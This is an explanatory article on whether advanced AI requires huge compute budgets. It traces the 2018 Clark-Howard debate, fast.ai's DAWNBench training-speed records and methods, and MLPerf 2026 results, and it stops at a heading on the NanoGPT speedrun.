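# Does frontier AI require huge compute budgets? Training-speed competitions and the concentration of AI power

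## The claim that advanced AI needs huge computers, and what is at stake

Compute is the amount of calculation it takes to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and the word also refers to the hardware that does the calculating. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Many people concluded that important AI work now needs enormous computers, so only the few organisations that can pay for them can do it. Others think that good ideas matter more and that small teams can still compete.

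Jack Clark and Jeremy Howard publicly argued opposite sides of this question in August 2018. Clark ran communications and policy at OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and wrote a newsletter called Import AI. He later co-founded Anthropic (introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*), which now builds some of the strongest models in the world. Howard had co-founded fast.ai, a small nonprofit that offers free courses in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large networks of simple mathematical units.

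That summer, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University reported training an image classifier in 6.6 minutes on 2,048 chips. Clark commented that, whatever the industry said about democratization, "advantages accrue to people with big computers". Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, quoted the remark and replied that people had been saying similar things for 25 years: "It's never been true, and there's no reason that will change." In the same post, he announced a result that seemed to prove his point. He and two collaborators had trained an image classifier on machines rented from Amazon faster than Google had on its own custom chips in DAWNBench, a training-speed competition at Stanford University.

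### Training, chips and the bill

An AI model of this kind is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a picture, to produce an output, such as the word "cat". Training sets these numbers. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) gives the example of a tool that separates cats from dogs. To build one, engineers feed the model many labelled pictures in batches. After each batch, the training program measures how wrong the model's guesses were and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough batches, the model can sort pictures not in the training set.

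Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, which can be counted. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. OpenAI's count for AlexNet starts with 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them. Each image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per pass, and each step is two operations. Multiplying by three accounts for correcting the model as well as running it. The total is a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

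An accelerator is a chip that does very many of these operations at once. The usual ones are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators that a firm designs for its own use, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), are called "custom silicon". A cluster is a set of machines, each holding several accelerators, connected by a fast network so that they can train one model together. Each chip processes its share of a batch of pictures, and the chips then combine their corrections over the network before starting the next batch. Combining the corrections takes time, so doubling the number of chips does not quite halve the training time.

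The cost of a training run is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the hourly price of one chip. In spring 2018 fast.ai trained a classifier on one rented machine with eight GPUs in about three hours. Those 24 chip-hours, at roughly a dollar each, cost about $25. The August run used 128 GPUs for 18 minutes, or 38 chip-hours, and cost around $40. Using sixteen times as many chips cut the training time tenfold and raised the cost by only 60 percent. In the slides for NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes using public cloud*, Yaroslav Bulatov, one of Howard's collaborators, gave an idealised version of this trade-off, equating one GPU for a week with 600 GPUs for 16 minutes. He added that ten machines that would cost $1.5 million to buy can be rented for about a dollar a minute.

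A dollar per chip-hour was a "spot" price, the discount rate at which Amazon sells spare capacity, and Howard put it at about a third of the ordinary rate. Renting saves a team from buying the hardware, but the bill still rises in proportion to the chip-hours used. A run that needs ten thousand times as many chip-hours as the August run would cost about $400,000 at the same rate.

### Howard's case

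Howard argues mainly from history that the advances practitioners rely on came from people who did something differently and seldom had the biggest machines. Howard's examples, none of which needed a large cluster, include dropout, which lets a network learn from a smaller dataset without simply memorising it; batch normalisation, which speeds up training; and the LSTM, a network design for sequences such as text.

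OpenAI's own analysis supports Howard here. An appendix lists important results that took modest compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimates that the Transformer experiment took about 15 times AlexNet's compute, which is roughly 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's. OpenAI wrote that massive compute is "certainly not a requirement to produce important results", although the analysis is mainly about how fast compute was growing.

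Howard also thinks that scarcity helps, and worried that friends at Google and OpenAI were losing their creativity because they could solve problems by adding hardware. On this view, a good experimenter with a slow computer should always beat a poor one with a fast computer. A favourite example is Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who found a way to train some networks five to ten times faster by making the parameter corrections far larger than the usual limits. No academic venue accepted the paper. A fast.ai student got the method working within 24 hours of hearing about it in class, and it became part of the group's competition entries.

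A team that needs a large cluster for 18 minutes can now rent one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered customers in 14 regions the type of machine that fast.ai used, on demand or at spot discounts of up to 90 percent. Previously, only employees of large laboratories could use such hardware. Amazon still owns the hardware, however, and it had given fast.ai free credits for the spring competition.

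Howard cared about the argument partly because of its effect on newcomers. In an interview with The Verge in May 2018, he said that the belief in bigness suits companies like Google because it persuades young researchers that they can do good work nowhere else. A year later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeremy Howard*, he described people who had decided not to learn deep learning at all for this reason. He also went further than in 2018, predicting that all the major AI breakthroughs of the next 20 years would be doable on a single GPU and saying that none of the big ones of the previous 20 years had needed more. That is not quite right even for AlexNet, which was trained on two GPUs for five to six days, though two gaming cards are still far less hardware than a data centre. More importantly, he limited the claim to showing that an idea has promise. One GPU was enough "to demonstrate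 that there's something to them", which can take much less computing than finding out how far an idea goes.

### Clark's case

A few days before Howard's post, Clark (2018) made the opposing case in *Import AI 106*, in a discussion of the Tencent result. He compared computers to telescopes, because a bigger one may let researchers see further. Deep learning is an experimental science in which researchers launch a training run, look at the result, adjust the settings and try again, and a bigger computer lets them do this faster and at larger scales. Clark worried that research could split into "low compute" and "high compute" environments, with universities in the first, and that programs that search automatically for better network designs could add to the advantage of those who already have the most compute.

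Clark (2018) then replied to Howard in *Import AI 107*. Clark agreed that cheap training on rented machines lets more scientists run large experiments, and called Howard's list of ideas that needed no big cluster "interesting". Clark still had an intuition that larger compute would matter, and promised to write down predictions that could prove it wrong. Clark also pointed out that $40 a run is a little too expensive for someone who wants to run many experiments. A thousand runs at that price cost $40,000.

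There was little evidence for Clark's side at the time. The same newsletter covered a Google project that used a lot of computation to search for a replacement for backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter. The formulas the project found trained networks faster at first but did no better than backpropagation in longer runs.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

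Clark and Howard were partly talking past each other, because "big results need big compute" can mean at least four things:

1. Reaching a level of performance that somebody else has already reached takes large compute.
2. Reaching the frontier first, which means building one of the most capable models in existence at the time, takes large compute.
3. Doing the research that finds better methods takes large compute.
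4. Running a finished model for many users takes large compute.

A training-speed competition measures catching up, since the organisers set a target they already know can be reached. DAWNBench's ImageNet target was 93 percent accuracy. Fast.ai's August run is weaker evidence than it looks that catching up doesn't require a large cluster, because the small team briefly rented 128 accelerators, as many as Google's entry used. The spring run on a single machine is better evidence. It took about three hours, compared with half an hour on Google's cluster, and cost $25, which Howard told The Verge is good enough for most purposes.

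A speed contest needs a target set in advance, and nobody can set one for a model more capable than any that exists, so these contests cannot settle whether small teams can compete at the frontier. OpenAI's argument was about such models, and its analysis found that within many areas more compute led "predictably to better performance". Matei Zaharia, a Stanford professor who helped create DAWNBench, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *A small team of student AI coders beats Google's machine-learning code* (2018). He praised the fast.ai result but said that many AI tasks still called for large amounts of data and compute. OpenAI's growth trend was less solid than the link between compute and performance. It implied about ten doublings in three years, but a later check, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the largest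 runs between 2018 and 2021. That slowdown does not show that more compute had stopped improving performance.

Howard's historical argument is strongest for research, but it covers how ideas begin better than how they develop. For example, Howard was an early advocate of fine-tuning, which means further training a model on a narrower task after it has learned from general data. The interviewers at Latent Space noted in 2023 that the field took about five years to accept the idea, and suggested that it might have done so sooner if Howard had had OpenAI's compute and reach. Howard said much the same, recalling the lack of "a big set of computers to fine tune huge transformer models". Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational power and the social impact of artificial intelligence* that hardware also shapes which methods researchers choose, as well as how fast they work. Howard's advice to test ideas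 on small datasets assumes that the ideas that work best there will also work best on large ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

The 2018 exchange barely discussed the separate expense of running a model. Developers pay for a training run once, but every answer to a user takes more computing, called inference. OpenAI estimated that inference already made up most neural network computing in 2018. A company with many users therefore needs a large fleet of chips even if it trained its model cheaply, and OpenAI noted that such a company can use part of the fleet for training.

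Another claim often comes with these four, that serious work needs custom chips. The August run is good evidence against it, since it beat Google's TPU cluster with the same number of processors, using GPUs that anyone could rent. Howard admitted that the comparison was tricky because the chips differ. He also objected to TPUs for reasons other than speed. Using them meant accepting Google's chip, software and cloud together, and programmers could not write code directly for the chip, which ruled out some kinds of network.

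A result can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. If a university group matched last year's best language model for a few thousand dollars, that would show that catching up had become cheap, but not that the group could have built the model a year earlier or could afford to serve it to a hundred million people.

### Why the answer matters

People who worry about catastrophic risk see a danger whether or not advanced AI needs huge computers. If only a few organisations can build the strongest AI, they may gain power that nobody else can check. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) expects AI systems to keep getting bigger and more expensive, and warns that power concentrated in a few organisations, or in the AI itself, could be the "default path". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that the greatest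 risks of a technology have tended to come from the people who control it. If many groups can build such systems, dangerous abilities spread along with useful ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, sees this as a recurring problem, since deeper understanding gives people more power to damage the world as well as to improve it. Reducing one danger can worsen the other. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power, and Keep The Future Human, which favours firm limits on the most general AI, leaves open whether society can reduce that concentration without weakening safety and security.

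## The DAWNBench competition: what was measured and who won

Howard's evidence came from DAWNBench, a contest that the research project Stanford DAWN opened in November 2017. The first round closed on 20 April 2018, but the organisers accepted entries until 27 March 2020, and fast.ai's 18-minute run was one of the later ones. In the first round, Google trained an ImageNet classifier fastest and fast.ai came fourth, though fast.ai won both training contests on a smaller dataset.

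### Three tasks and four rankings

*DAWNBench*, by Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues, let entrants choose among three tasks, each with a score that the model had to reach. The first used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The target was 93 percent "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the right label had to be among the model's five best guesses for 93 percent of a separate set of photographs. The second used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and frogs, and the model's first guess had to be right 94 percent of the time. The third task, answering questions about a passage of text, played little part in the argument about compute.

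For each task the organisers kept four rankings: the time to train a model, the cost of training it, the time the trained model takes to process one picture or question, and the cost of processing 10,000 of them. A team that rents more machines can rise in the training-time ranking while falling in the training-cost ranking. Coleman and colleagues based costs on the ordinary price of rented cloud machines and barred spot prices because they fluctuate. Entrants could also skip the cost ranking, as Google did for its large cluster.

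The target was fixed, but entrants could change nearly everything else, including the network, software, chips and training recipe. This suited inventive small teams but made it hard to tell from the results which chips were best. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives this problem as one reason for designing a successor contest, MLPerf, with stricter rules.

### Why the clock ran until the model was accurate

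Most earlier benchmarks measured throughput, the number of images a system processes per second. DAWNBench measured time-to-accuracy, the time a system needs to train a model to a fixed accuracy on data held out from training. A simple formula connects the two:

training time = (number of passes through the data × images per pass) ÷ images per second

Throughput is only the denominator of this fraction. Many tricks that raise throughput also increase the number of passes over the data needed to reach the target, or prevent the model from reaching it.

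Batch size, the number of images a system processes before each update to its parameters, is the standard example of why higher throughput doesn't always mean faster training. Large batches keep a chip busy, which raises throughput, but the model gets fewer updates per pass through the data. Coleman and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, 256 and 2,048 images. The largest batch gave the best throughput, and the smallest gave the best accuracy per pass. The middle size was the best compromise. It reached 93.38 percent accuracy, within half a point of the best, and trained 1.9 times faster than the smallest batch.

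The same thing happens on ImageNet. In MLPerf's first round, a standard network took about 64 passes to reach its target with batches of about 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000, or roughly 30 percent more computation, according to Mattson and colleagues. The larger batches may still be worth using because they let more chips share the work.

Speed-ups also combine unpredictably. Stanford DAWN's launch post, *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), describes one method that made training 3.1 times faster on a small dataset and another that made it 3 times faster. The organisers asked whether the two together would make training 9.3 times faster, and whether the gain would hold on ImageNet. The only way to find out was to time a full training run.

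### The ImageNet records

The entries below come from the full ImageNet table that Stanford DAWN published. The V100 was Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU at the time of the contest, and the K80 and M60 were older models. DIU, where Howard's collaborator Yaroslav Bulatov worked, is the US Defense Department's innovation unit in Silicon Valley.

| Listed | Entrant | Hardware | Time to 93% | Price at ordinary rates |
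|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Stanford (baseline) | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 h | $2,323 |
| Oct 2017 | Stanford (baseline) | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | $1,113 |
| Jan 2018 | DIU | 8 V100 GPUs | 14 h 38 min | $358 |
| Apr 2018 | Intel | 128 machines without GPUs | 3 h 26 min | not given |
| Apr 2018 | fast.ai | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 h 57 min | $72 |
| Apr 2018 | Google | 128 TPU chips (half a "Pod") | 30 min 43 s | not given |
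| Sep 2018 | fast.ai and DIU | 32 V100 GPUs | 29 min 43 s | $48 |
| Sep 2018 | fast.ai and DIU | 64 V100 GPUs | 18 min 53 s | $62 |
| Sep 2018 | fast.ai and DIU | 128 V100 GPUs | 18 min 6 s | $118 |
| Dec 2018 | Huawei | 128 V100 GPUs | 9 min 22 s | not given |
| May 2019 | Huawei | 128 V100 GPUs | 2 min 43 s | not given |
| Mar 2020 | Alibaba | 16 cloud machines | 2 min 38 s | $14 |

The baselines make the progress look greater than it was. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reported a 477-fold speed-up by April 2018. That figure compares Google's 128 TPU chips with eight old GPUs, which were training a network about three times as deep.

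The fairest test of Howard's view is to compare DIU's January entry with fast.ai's April entry. Both teams trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on the same type of rented Amazon machine with eight V100 GPUs. Fast.ai's run was five times faster. Since the hardware was the same, the whole gain came from software and training methods. Fast.ai's single machine also beat Intel's cluster of 128, although Intel's machines had no GPUs.

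At the April deadline, however, Stanford DAWN ranked Google first, second and third on ImageNet training time. Google also took the first two places for cost, at $49.30 and $58.53 on a single rented TPU device, and fast.ai came third at $72.40. Google's cheapest entry used AmoebaNet, a network designed by a search program. Clark had worried that this kind of automatic search would favour whoever has the most compute. AmoebaNet cost only 16 percent less than ResNet-50 on the same device, and Petrik noted that, unlike ResNet-50, it could not be trained across half a Pod. The $49.30 excludes the cost of the search.

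In April, Howard claimed the fastest times on publicly available machines, on GPUs and on a single machine, but not the fastest overall. The August run aimed for the overall record and set it within DAWNBench, but Tencent had already recorded a faster time outside the competition, 6.6 minutes on 2,048 chips.

The 18-minute run used as many chips as Google's entry, so the team's other September entries are better evidence that a smaller system can beat a larger one. The 32-GPU run beat Google's time by a minute with a quarter as many chips. That lead is thin because, according to Petrik, Google's run took only 24 minutes without checkpointing (saving copies of the model during training).

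Large companies took the record back within months. Huawei used 128 V100 GPUs, as fast.ai and DIU had, but with a faster network between its machines. It halved the time in December 2018 and had cut it to 2 minutes 43 seconds by the following May. The last version of the contest's main page, Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, lists Alibaba first, Huawei second and third, and the two fastest runs by fast.ai and DIU fourth and fifth.

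Custom chips kept their cost advantage longer than their speed advantage. In September 2018 Google listed a run on one rented TPU device that took 2 hours 45 minutes and cost $12.60. It was faster than fast.ai's April run and cost half as much, even after fast.ai's spot discount. When the competition closed, the cheapest entry was Alibaba's, which cost $7.43 on a single machine.

### Winning CIFAR-10 for 26 cents

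Fast.ai's clearest wins came on CIFAR-10, the smaller dataset. When the group decided to compete, the fastest entry took a little over an hour. Fast.ai's fastest run took 2 minutes 54 seconds on eight GPUs, and its cheapest took 6 minutes 45 seconds on one GPU and cost $0.26.

Stanford's cheapest baseline had cost $8.35, about 32 times as much as fast.ai's run. But it ran for over nine hours on one K80, an older and slower GPU, so part of the saving came from newer hardware. DIU's entry in the Stanford DAWN table for CIFAR-10 is a better comparison. In January 2018 it reached the target on a single V100 in 1 hour 8 minutes for $3.46. Fast.ai also used a V100 and was ten times faster.

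The cost ranking also depended on which company rented out the chip. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student competing independently, trained a model on one V100 in 5 minutes 41 seconds, a minute faster than fast.ai's cheapest run. His run cost $0.29 at Amazon's rate. Fast.ai won the category by three cents because it rented from a smaller company, Paperspace, which charged about a quarter less per hour.

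These records did not last either. By 2019 Baidu had reached the same accuracy for $0.02, and by the end of that year another team had done it in ten seconds on eight GPUs.

### How fast.ai trained faster

A training run gets faster if the system processes more images per second or needs fewer passes through the data. In the slides *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, Bulatov estimated the speedup from each. The best code for ResNet-50 processed about five times as many images per second as the "official" code, and a well-tuned run needed about 2.5 times fewer passes than a typical one. Together, these make training about 12 times faster on a single machine. Fast.ai combined several methods to achieve this speedup.

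The learning rate sets how far each correction moves a model's parameters. Engineers usually start it near 0.1 and divide it by ten each time progress stalls. In *Super-Convergence* (2017), Smith and Topin instead raised it steadily to as high as 3, then lowered it far below its starting value. With this schedule, a 56-layer network reached 92.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 corrections, while the usual schedule peaked at 91.2 percent after about 80,000.

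Smith and Topin's explanation is that very large steps stop the network from memorising its training pictures. Engineers then have to relax their other safeguards against memorising, or the network learns too little. They can check whether the method will work with a short trial run, raising the learning rate slowly from near zero and watching for the point at which accuracy starts to fall. For some networks, accuracy stays high over an unusually wide range of learning rates, which Smith and Topin took as a sign that super-convergence is possible.

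With super-convergence, fast.ai reached the CIFAR-10 target in about 15 minutes, and a smaller network cut that to 10. Howard reported that the method did not fully carry over to ImageNet, so the team needed another approach there. At very high learning rates, the model could not reach 93 percent accuracy, and Smith's own ImageNet results had also been less accurate than other researchers'.

**Progressive resizing.** Fast.ai began training on shrunken images and enlarged them as training went on, starting at 128 pixels on a side and finishing at 288, where 224 is usual. The computation per image grows roughly with the number of pixels, so a 128-pixel image takes about a third as much as a 224-pixel one. Small images are enough early in training, when the model is only learning the general look of a cat or a dog, but telling similar breeds apart takes more detail.

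According to Bulatov, the later version processed 17,000 images a second in its first stage, 5,800 in its second and 3,300 in its third. At those speeds one pass through ImageNet takes about 75 seconds in the first stage and six and a half minutes in the third. Howard thought that training on images of several sizes also helped the model to generalise, so the method improved accuracy as well as speed. Other researchers had used similar techniques to generate and sharpen images, but Howard knew of nobody who had used them for classification.

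**Half-precision arithmetic.** Computers normally store each number in a neural network in 32 bits. The V100 has circuits called Tensor Cores that are much faster but work only with 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 16 bits can spoil training, and few people had made it work reliably. Nvidia gave fast.ai a working example, which Andrew Shaw, a member of the team, built into fast.ai's software.

Most photographs are rectangular, but engineers usually test a classifier on a square cut from the middle, which discards the edges. In the August run, Howard and Shaw began testing the model on the whole picture instead, which cut the time needed to reach 93 percent accuracy by 23 percent. The team used rectangles only in testing, so the network learned no faster, but it could reach the required accuracy with less training. The rules allowed this, and using the whole picture is a real improvement for anyone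 who wants to classify photographs.

To use 16 machines, the team made each batch about 16 times larger and split it among them. Batches reached 24,000 images, which leaves only about 53 corrections per pass through ImageNet. With so few corrections, the size of each one matters a great deal. The team raised the learning rate gradually at the start and used its largest batches for some of the middle passes. Following Tencent's paper, it also stopped applying a standard safeguard against memorising to certain layers, which saved another couple of passes.

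### What the 18-minute run cost

The official price is $118.07 for the 18-minute run and $72.40 for the earlier three-hour run. The lower figures of $40 and $25 include the spot discount.

At Amazon's ordinary rate of about $3.06 per GPU-hour, the two official prices correspond to runs of roughly 24 and 38 GPU-hours. Howard put the spot discount at around 70 percent in August, which would bring $118 down to about $35. His figure of around $40 is consistent with this, since it also covered the machines' setup time. Howard objected to Stanford's rule against spot prices, arguing that they were quite stable and that sensible engineers would use them.

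In the September entries, adding chips soon brought diminishing returns. The 32-GPU run used about 16 GPU-hours and the 64-GPU run about 20. Going from 64 GPUs to 128 set the record, but it saved only 47 seconds and added $56 to the official price. The 128-GPU run used a different version of the training software from the other two, so the comparison is not exact, but the gain from the last doubling was clearly small.

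The $40 covers one successful run with settings already chosen, and leaves out the trial runs needed to find them. Bulatov's slides mention $100,000 of Amazon credits spent on "graduate student descent", a joke name for tuning settings by hand. Bulatov did not say which experiments the credits paid for, and some may have had nothing to do with this record. But if even a tenth of the credits went to the 18-minute recipe, the search cost at least 250 times as much as the run.

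The price also leaves out the team's time, and Amazon had donated the credits that fast.ai used in the spring. Not everyone could rent 16 of these machines at short notice, either. When discussing Amazon's limits in his slides, Bulatov mentions an account with $3 million, a dedicated representative and weeks of calls, then moves on to a newer procedure.

The $40 figure is still fair for anyone who wants to repeat the result. The team published its code, so a hospital or a small laboratory could then train its own classifier on a million images for about that price. Finding the training method cost much more. Clark's complaint that $40 a run is too much for heavy experimenting applies to the people who develop such methods.

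### Stanford's check of the entries

A DAWNBench entrant could have run the training many times and submitted the luckiest result, or tuned a model so closely to the test that it would fail on other pictures. Stanford DAWN's *An End-to-End Deep Learning Benchmark and Competition* also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since the project's sponsors included two of the entrants, Google and Intel. But every ImageNet and CIFAR-10 entrant had published its code, though the rules did not require it, so the organisers could rerun the entries to check them.

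Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* suggests that luck played a fairly small part in the results. When the team repeated the best single-machine entries, training times varied by less than 14 percent (the standard deviation as a share of the average), far less than the fivefold and tenfold gaps between entries. The repeated runs almost always reached the accuracy threshold. The main exception was fast.ai's type of CIFAR-10 entry, which missed it more often, and the organisers suspected that the rising and falling learning rate was the cause. So super-convergence seems to have made training faster but somewhat less reliable. This also affects the 26-cent price, because a run that misses the target has to be paid for again.

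To test whether the fast models worked on new pictures, the organisers collected about 2,800 photographs from Flickr. The model trained with fast.ai's 16-machine recipe got 91.3 percent of them right within five guesses, compared with 92.2 percent for a standard ResNet-50 trained at the usual speed. The organisers also adapted one of the fast ImageNet models to three narrower tasks. It did about as well as a standard model at telling cats from dogs and at naming butterflies, and 1.87 percent worse at the hardest task, recognising 200 kinds of bird.

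The analysis also found that all the entries ran far below their chips' top speed, the worst by a factor of about ten. In fast.ai's ImageNet entry, the GPUs spent about 85 percent of their time on operations that did not use the Tensor Cores. Google's TPUs did better, reaching 45 percent of their top speed with ResNet-50. Better software could remove much of this waste, which may help explain how Huawei cut its time by more than two-thirds between December and May with the same number and type of GPU.

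Communication between machines was another large loss. In Stanford's measurements, the GPUs inside one eight-GPU machine spent about 18 percent of each pass exchanging corrections, and this rose to 53 percent when the work was spread over several Amazon machines. Bulatov estimated a smaller loss, with the 16-machine run reaching 85 percent of ideal speed. The official times fit Stanford's measurements better. The 128-GPU run had four times as many GPUs as the 32-GPU run but was only 1.6 times faster, though part of that gap comes from the extra passes that large batches need. A large company can buy a fast network between machines, but it is expensive, and a small team renting by the minute may not get one.

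### A target that others had already passed

Models had already passed both of the thresholds that Coleman and colleagues described as state-of-the-art. In December 2017, four months before the deadline, one entrant used eight GPUs to train a deeper network to 93.94 percent on ImageNet in under two days. An April 2018 entry reached 95.29 percent on CIFAR-10, where the target was 94 percent. Every contestant knew that the targets were reachable and roughly how to reach them.

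The results that followed are good evidence that repeating a known result gets cheap very fast. The lowest official price for the ImageNet target fell from $1,113 in October 2017 to $7.43 in March 2020, a factor of 150. Small teams contributed to that drop without using custom chips or owning any of the hardware. Howard was right about this much, and the five-fold gain on identical machines in early 2018 is hard to explain except by good ideas.

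The results are much less informative about higher accuracy targets. The organisers compared training recipes with different goals and found that a recipe tuned to reach 91 or 92 percent as fast as possible could leave the model unable to reach 93 percent. Similarly, the fastest recipe for reaching 93 percent may leave a model unable to reach 95 percent.

Entrants also had no reason to train past the threshold, because the rankings gave no credit for higher accuracy. Intel's entry finished at 93.02 percent, Google's fastest at 93.03, Alibaba's at 93.04 and the 18-minute run at 93.11. With a few more hours on the same machines, some of these teams could perhaps have trained a better classifier than anyone had built before, but it would have ranked below the entries that stopped at 93 percent.

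## Later competitions: MLPerf and the language-model speedruns

A DAWNBench record could come from a better training method, a bigger cluster or both. Later contests mostly hold either the network or the hardware constant. In the main division of MLPerf, everyone trains the same network, and companies can use as many chips as they like. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, everyone uses the same eight chips and may change almost anything else. Parameter Golf, which OpenAI held in March and April 2026, limited the chips, the training time and the size of the finished model.

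| Contest | Fixed | Open to entrants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | dataset, accuracy target | network, method, software, hardware | time or cost |
| MLPerf, Closed division | dataset, target, network, most settings | hardware, software | time |
| MLPerf, Open division | dataset, target | network, method, software, hardware | time |
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | target, eight H100 GPUs | network, method, software | time |
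| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | data, target, network | rule for correcting the parameters, and its settings | number of corrections |
| Parameter Golf | ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, 16-megabyte limit | network, method, software | prediction error |

### MLPerf: the same network on any number of chips

MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, publishes a sample program for each task. Entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as the sample program, while those in the Open division may use a different one (MLCommons, *MLPerf Training*). Some tasks restrict entrants further. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model, they may tune only the batch size, the learning rate and the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises (MLCommons 2026).

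Luck also counts for less than it did in DAWNBench. Entrants in the GPT-OSS task must submit ten runs, and MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest and averages the rest. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the sample program would with the same settings, the organisers adjust its time to the expected number of passes. Such rules would exclude Fast.ai's progressive resizing and super-convergence, leaving more chips, faster chips or better software as the only ways for a company to win.

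The version 6.0 results, from June 2026, show how large the number of chips can get. The times below come from the entrants' statements in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), except the one for the 512-GPU run, which NVIDIA reported.

| Model | GPUs | Time to target | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 96.46 min | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 26.98 min | 29 |
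| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 | 7.43 min | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 5.54 min | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 4,096 | 3.09 min | 211 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 | 2.02 min | 276 |

The largest cluster always wins, but total chip time rises with cluster size. With 64 times as many GPUs, the GPT-OSS run was 13 times faster and used about five times as many GPU-hours, although the 512 GPUs in the larger run were also a newer type. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, produced all three DeepSeek-V3 results on one type of chip. It called the scaling near-linear, but four times as many GPUs made its run only 2.7 times faster.

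Nvidia reported that software changes also sped up training, by 93 percent for GPT-OSS and over 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3. It rewrote its code to keep the main processor out of the training loop and used faster GPU routines. Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven benchmarks in the round, using between 64 and 8,192 GPUs.

### What the two-minute DeepSeek run did

The DeepSeek-V3 result is easy to misread because the run covered a very small part of the training that such a model needs. CoreWeave announced the result under the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes", but in a later copy of the post it changed this to "DeepSeek-V3 Benchmark", which is accurate.

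Entrants start the timed run from a checkpoint of a model that has already been through pretraining, and train it until the validation loss falls to 3.6 (MLCommons, 2026). The benchmark splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) differently from DeepSeek's own software, so the organisers adapted the checkpoint beforehand by training it for 50 more steps, or updates to the parameters. They describe the whole benchmark as "only a small slice" of full training.

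A rough calculation shows how small the run was. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the method OpenAI used for AlexNet, each token takes 37 billion × 2 × 3, or about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. NVIDIA's highest reported speed for this model is 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, on a 256-GPU system. At that speed, 8,192 GPUs perform about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2.02 minutes, enough for about 7 billion tokens. The rules require batches of at least 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens each, so the run lasted about 120 steps at most. Developers train models of this size on trillions of tokens.

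The batch-size rule also favours big clusters. MLCommons found that the model trained efficiently with batches as small as 512 passages, but set a higher minimum to match DeepSeek's own practice and to keep entrants from setting records with tiny batches that nobody would use in production. Those aims are reasonable for a test of production hardware, but the rule removes one of the main ways a small system can save computation.

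An entry in the Open division gives an idea of how much tuning matters. HPE, a server maker, trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, on a single rack of 72 GPUs. According to HPE's statement, published by MLCommons, shortening the warm-up to 150 steps cut the training time from 475 minutes to 158, and using smaller batches as well cut it to 50, all on the same hardware. The fastest entry for this model, which NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits to Microsoft Azure, took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. Azure was seven times faster than HPE but used about 965 GPU-hours, compared with HPE's 60. Tuning settings for a fixed target may not produce a better model in a full training run, but HPE's nearly tenfold gain is as large as anything fast.ai achieved on one machine.

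### Who enters MLPerf

MLCommons (2026) named 24 submitters in June, who entered 95 different systems. Nearly all the submitters sell AI hardware or rent it out, including the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Google, server makers such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and cloud companies such as Oracle, CoreWeave and Lambda. No university submitted, and neither did OpenAI or Anthropic.

Most of these companies use the benchmark to show customers what their machines can do, so few have any reason to look for training methods that need fewer machines. KRAI, a benchmarking firm from Cambridge, England, is one of the smaller entrants. It tested Isambard-AI, the British government's national AI research computer, using at most 64 of its 5,448 chips.

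Renting has become easier since 2018. The June round had more than twice as many cloud systems as the previous one, six months earlier. MLCommons also designed the GPT-OSS task for organisations that cannot afford to train the largest models. The task starts from random parameters and can run on one eight-GPU machine, on which Lambda's entry took 96 minutes. But like the DeepSeek task, it covers only a small part of full training. MLPerf is therefore good evidence of how fast different machines run and how much speed a company can buy with a larger cluster. It provides almost no evidence of what a small team could achieve with clever methods, because the main division prohibits most of them.

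### The NanoGPT speedrun: the same eight GPUs and any method

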